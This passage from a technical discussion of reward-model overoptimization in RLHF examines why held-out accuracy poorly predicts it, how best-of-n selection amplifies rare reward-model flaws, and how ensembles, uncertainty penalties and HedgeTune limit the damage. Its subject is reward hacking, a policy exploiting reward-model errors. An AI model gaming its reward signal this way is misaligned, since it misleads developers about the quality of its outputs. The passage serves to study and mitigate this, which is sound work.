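Filters can also worsen overoptimization by dropping most of the pairs on a rare topic. With so little data on that topic, the reward model can make errors that a policy trained on such prompts learns to exploit. The average gold reward over all prompts might hardly change, so direct tests should also include separate gold reward curves for small topics.

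### Whether accuracy predicts overoptimization

Most papers on cleaning report the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, because it is quick to measure. This is not enough to show that cleaning reduces overoptimization, because higher accuracy does not reliably mean less overoptimization.

Large differences in reward model accuracy do matter. A policy gains nothing from a reward model that ranks pairs at random, and more training data tends to improve both accuracy and peak gold reward. Small differences are much less informative. Of the five reward models that Coste and colleagues trained on correct labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. Five models with similar losses cannot establish a general rule, but the gains that cleaning papers report are often small too. Similarly, Eisenstein and colleagues'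 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy but often chose different winners from 16 responses.

A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still be overoptimized, because accuracy counts all pairs equally while optimization concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, the score equaled the true reward for most of 60,000 responses to a single prompt, but they reversed the relationship at the top of the range. If the reversal only reorders the top 5% of responses among themselves, the reward model still ranks 99.75% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-n still overoptimized. From about n = 50, a softened version of the search, tuned to avoid the worst of the reversal, did about 10% better than best-of-n on their measure of true reward.

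The harm can be much larger if the overrated responses are bad. Suppose one response in a thousand exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets the highest score, but has the lowest gold reward.

| Test | How often the flaw shows |
|---|---|
| One random pair | 0.2% |
| Best of 16 | 1.6% |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% |

In a validation set of 2,000 pairs, about four would involve the flaw, too few to notice. But in best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000, most of the selected responses would be the worst possible response. Cleaning would not help much, because a dataset sampled from the starting model would have few pairs that show the flaw, and those few may already be labeled correctly.

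Accuracy also ignores the scale of the scores, which determines how strongly a given KL penalty restrains the policy.

Validation labels usually contain errors too. If a fraction e of them are flipped at random, the measured difference in accuracy between two reward models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. With e = 0.25, a reward model that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 65%. Systematic errors can even reverse the order. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the ordinarily trained reward model scored higher on the original validation labels than the denoised ones, so a developer selecting by that accuracy would have chosen it, even though it produced the erratic rise in KL divergence.

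Reward model accuracy is more useful when the test pairs resemble what the policy will produce. A developer can run best-of-n with the new reward model, pair the top-scoring responses with ordinary ones, and have people label those pairs. Reward model errors that are rare on the original dataset are common on these pairs, because best-of-n tends to select responses that the model overrates.

### Remedies that leave the labels alone

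Some remedies work on the optimization instead of the data. Coste and colleagues combined five reward models, trained on the same pairs with different seeds, in three ways. The first takes the average score. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest of the five. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

score = mean of the five scores − λ × variance of the five scores.

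With 25% of the labels flipped, optimizing the average score with best-of-n still led to overoptimization, while optimizing the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted score did not. Under PPO, these two scores reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing it took a penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lose a good deal of gold reward.

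Reward models trained this way share many errors, but the five evidently still differ enough on the responses a policy finds for the penalty to help. Flipped labels seem to cause some of these differences, since the variance among the five was much higher from the start of PPO when the training data contained flips. One explanation is that each model memorizes the wrong labels differently. The penalty then discourages the policy from exploiting any one model's mistakes, even if nobody knows which labels caused them.

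Ensembles also helped when every label was correct. They raised the final gold reward under best-of-n by up to about 30% without flipped labels and 75% with them. This difference almost disappeared in direct comparisons with single reward models, where the uncertainty-weighted ensemble won 57.2% of the time without flipped labels and 58.2% with them. Much of what ensembles correct is therefore unrelated to wrong labels, and cleaning would not fix it.

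Another approach is to stop optimizing before the gold reward starts to fall. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of responses with both reward-model scores and gold rewards to calculate the n at which the expected gold reward stops rising. It can also tune a softer form of best-of-n, which picks each response with a probability that grows with its score instead of always taking the top one. Both methods limit the damage from a flawed reward model, but they don't make it better at ranking responses, as successful cleaning would. They therefore cannot replace cleaning where the labels favor the wrong thing, and neither can an ensemble trained on those labels.

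The remedies can be combined, and the sample of gold rewards that HedgeTune needs could also be used to compare cleaned and uncleaned data. Where no trusted reward model exists, a developer could ask people to compare the winners from the cleaned reward model with those from the random-removal control at n = 4, 16, 64 and 256. With 400 comparisons at each n, the win rates would be uncertain by about 5 percentage points. If cleaning reduces overoptimization, its advantage should grow as n rises. An advantage that is largest at n = 4 and then shrinks would suggest a filter like B in the table above, which helps at first but does harm under stronger optimization.
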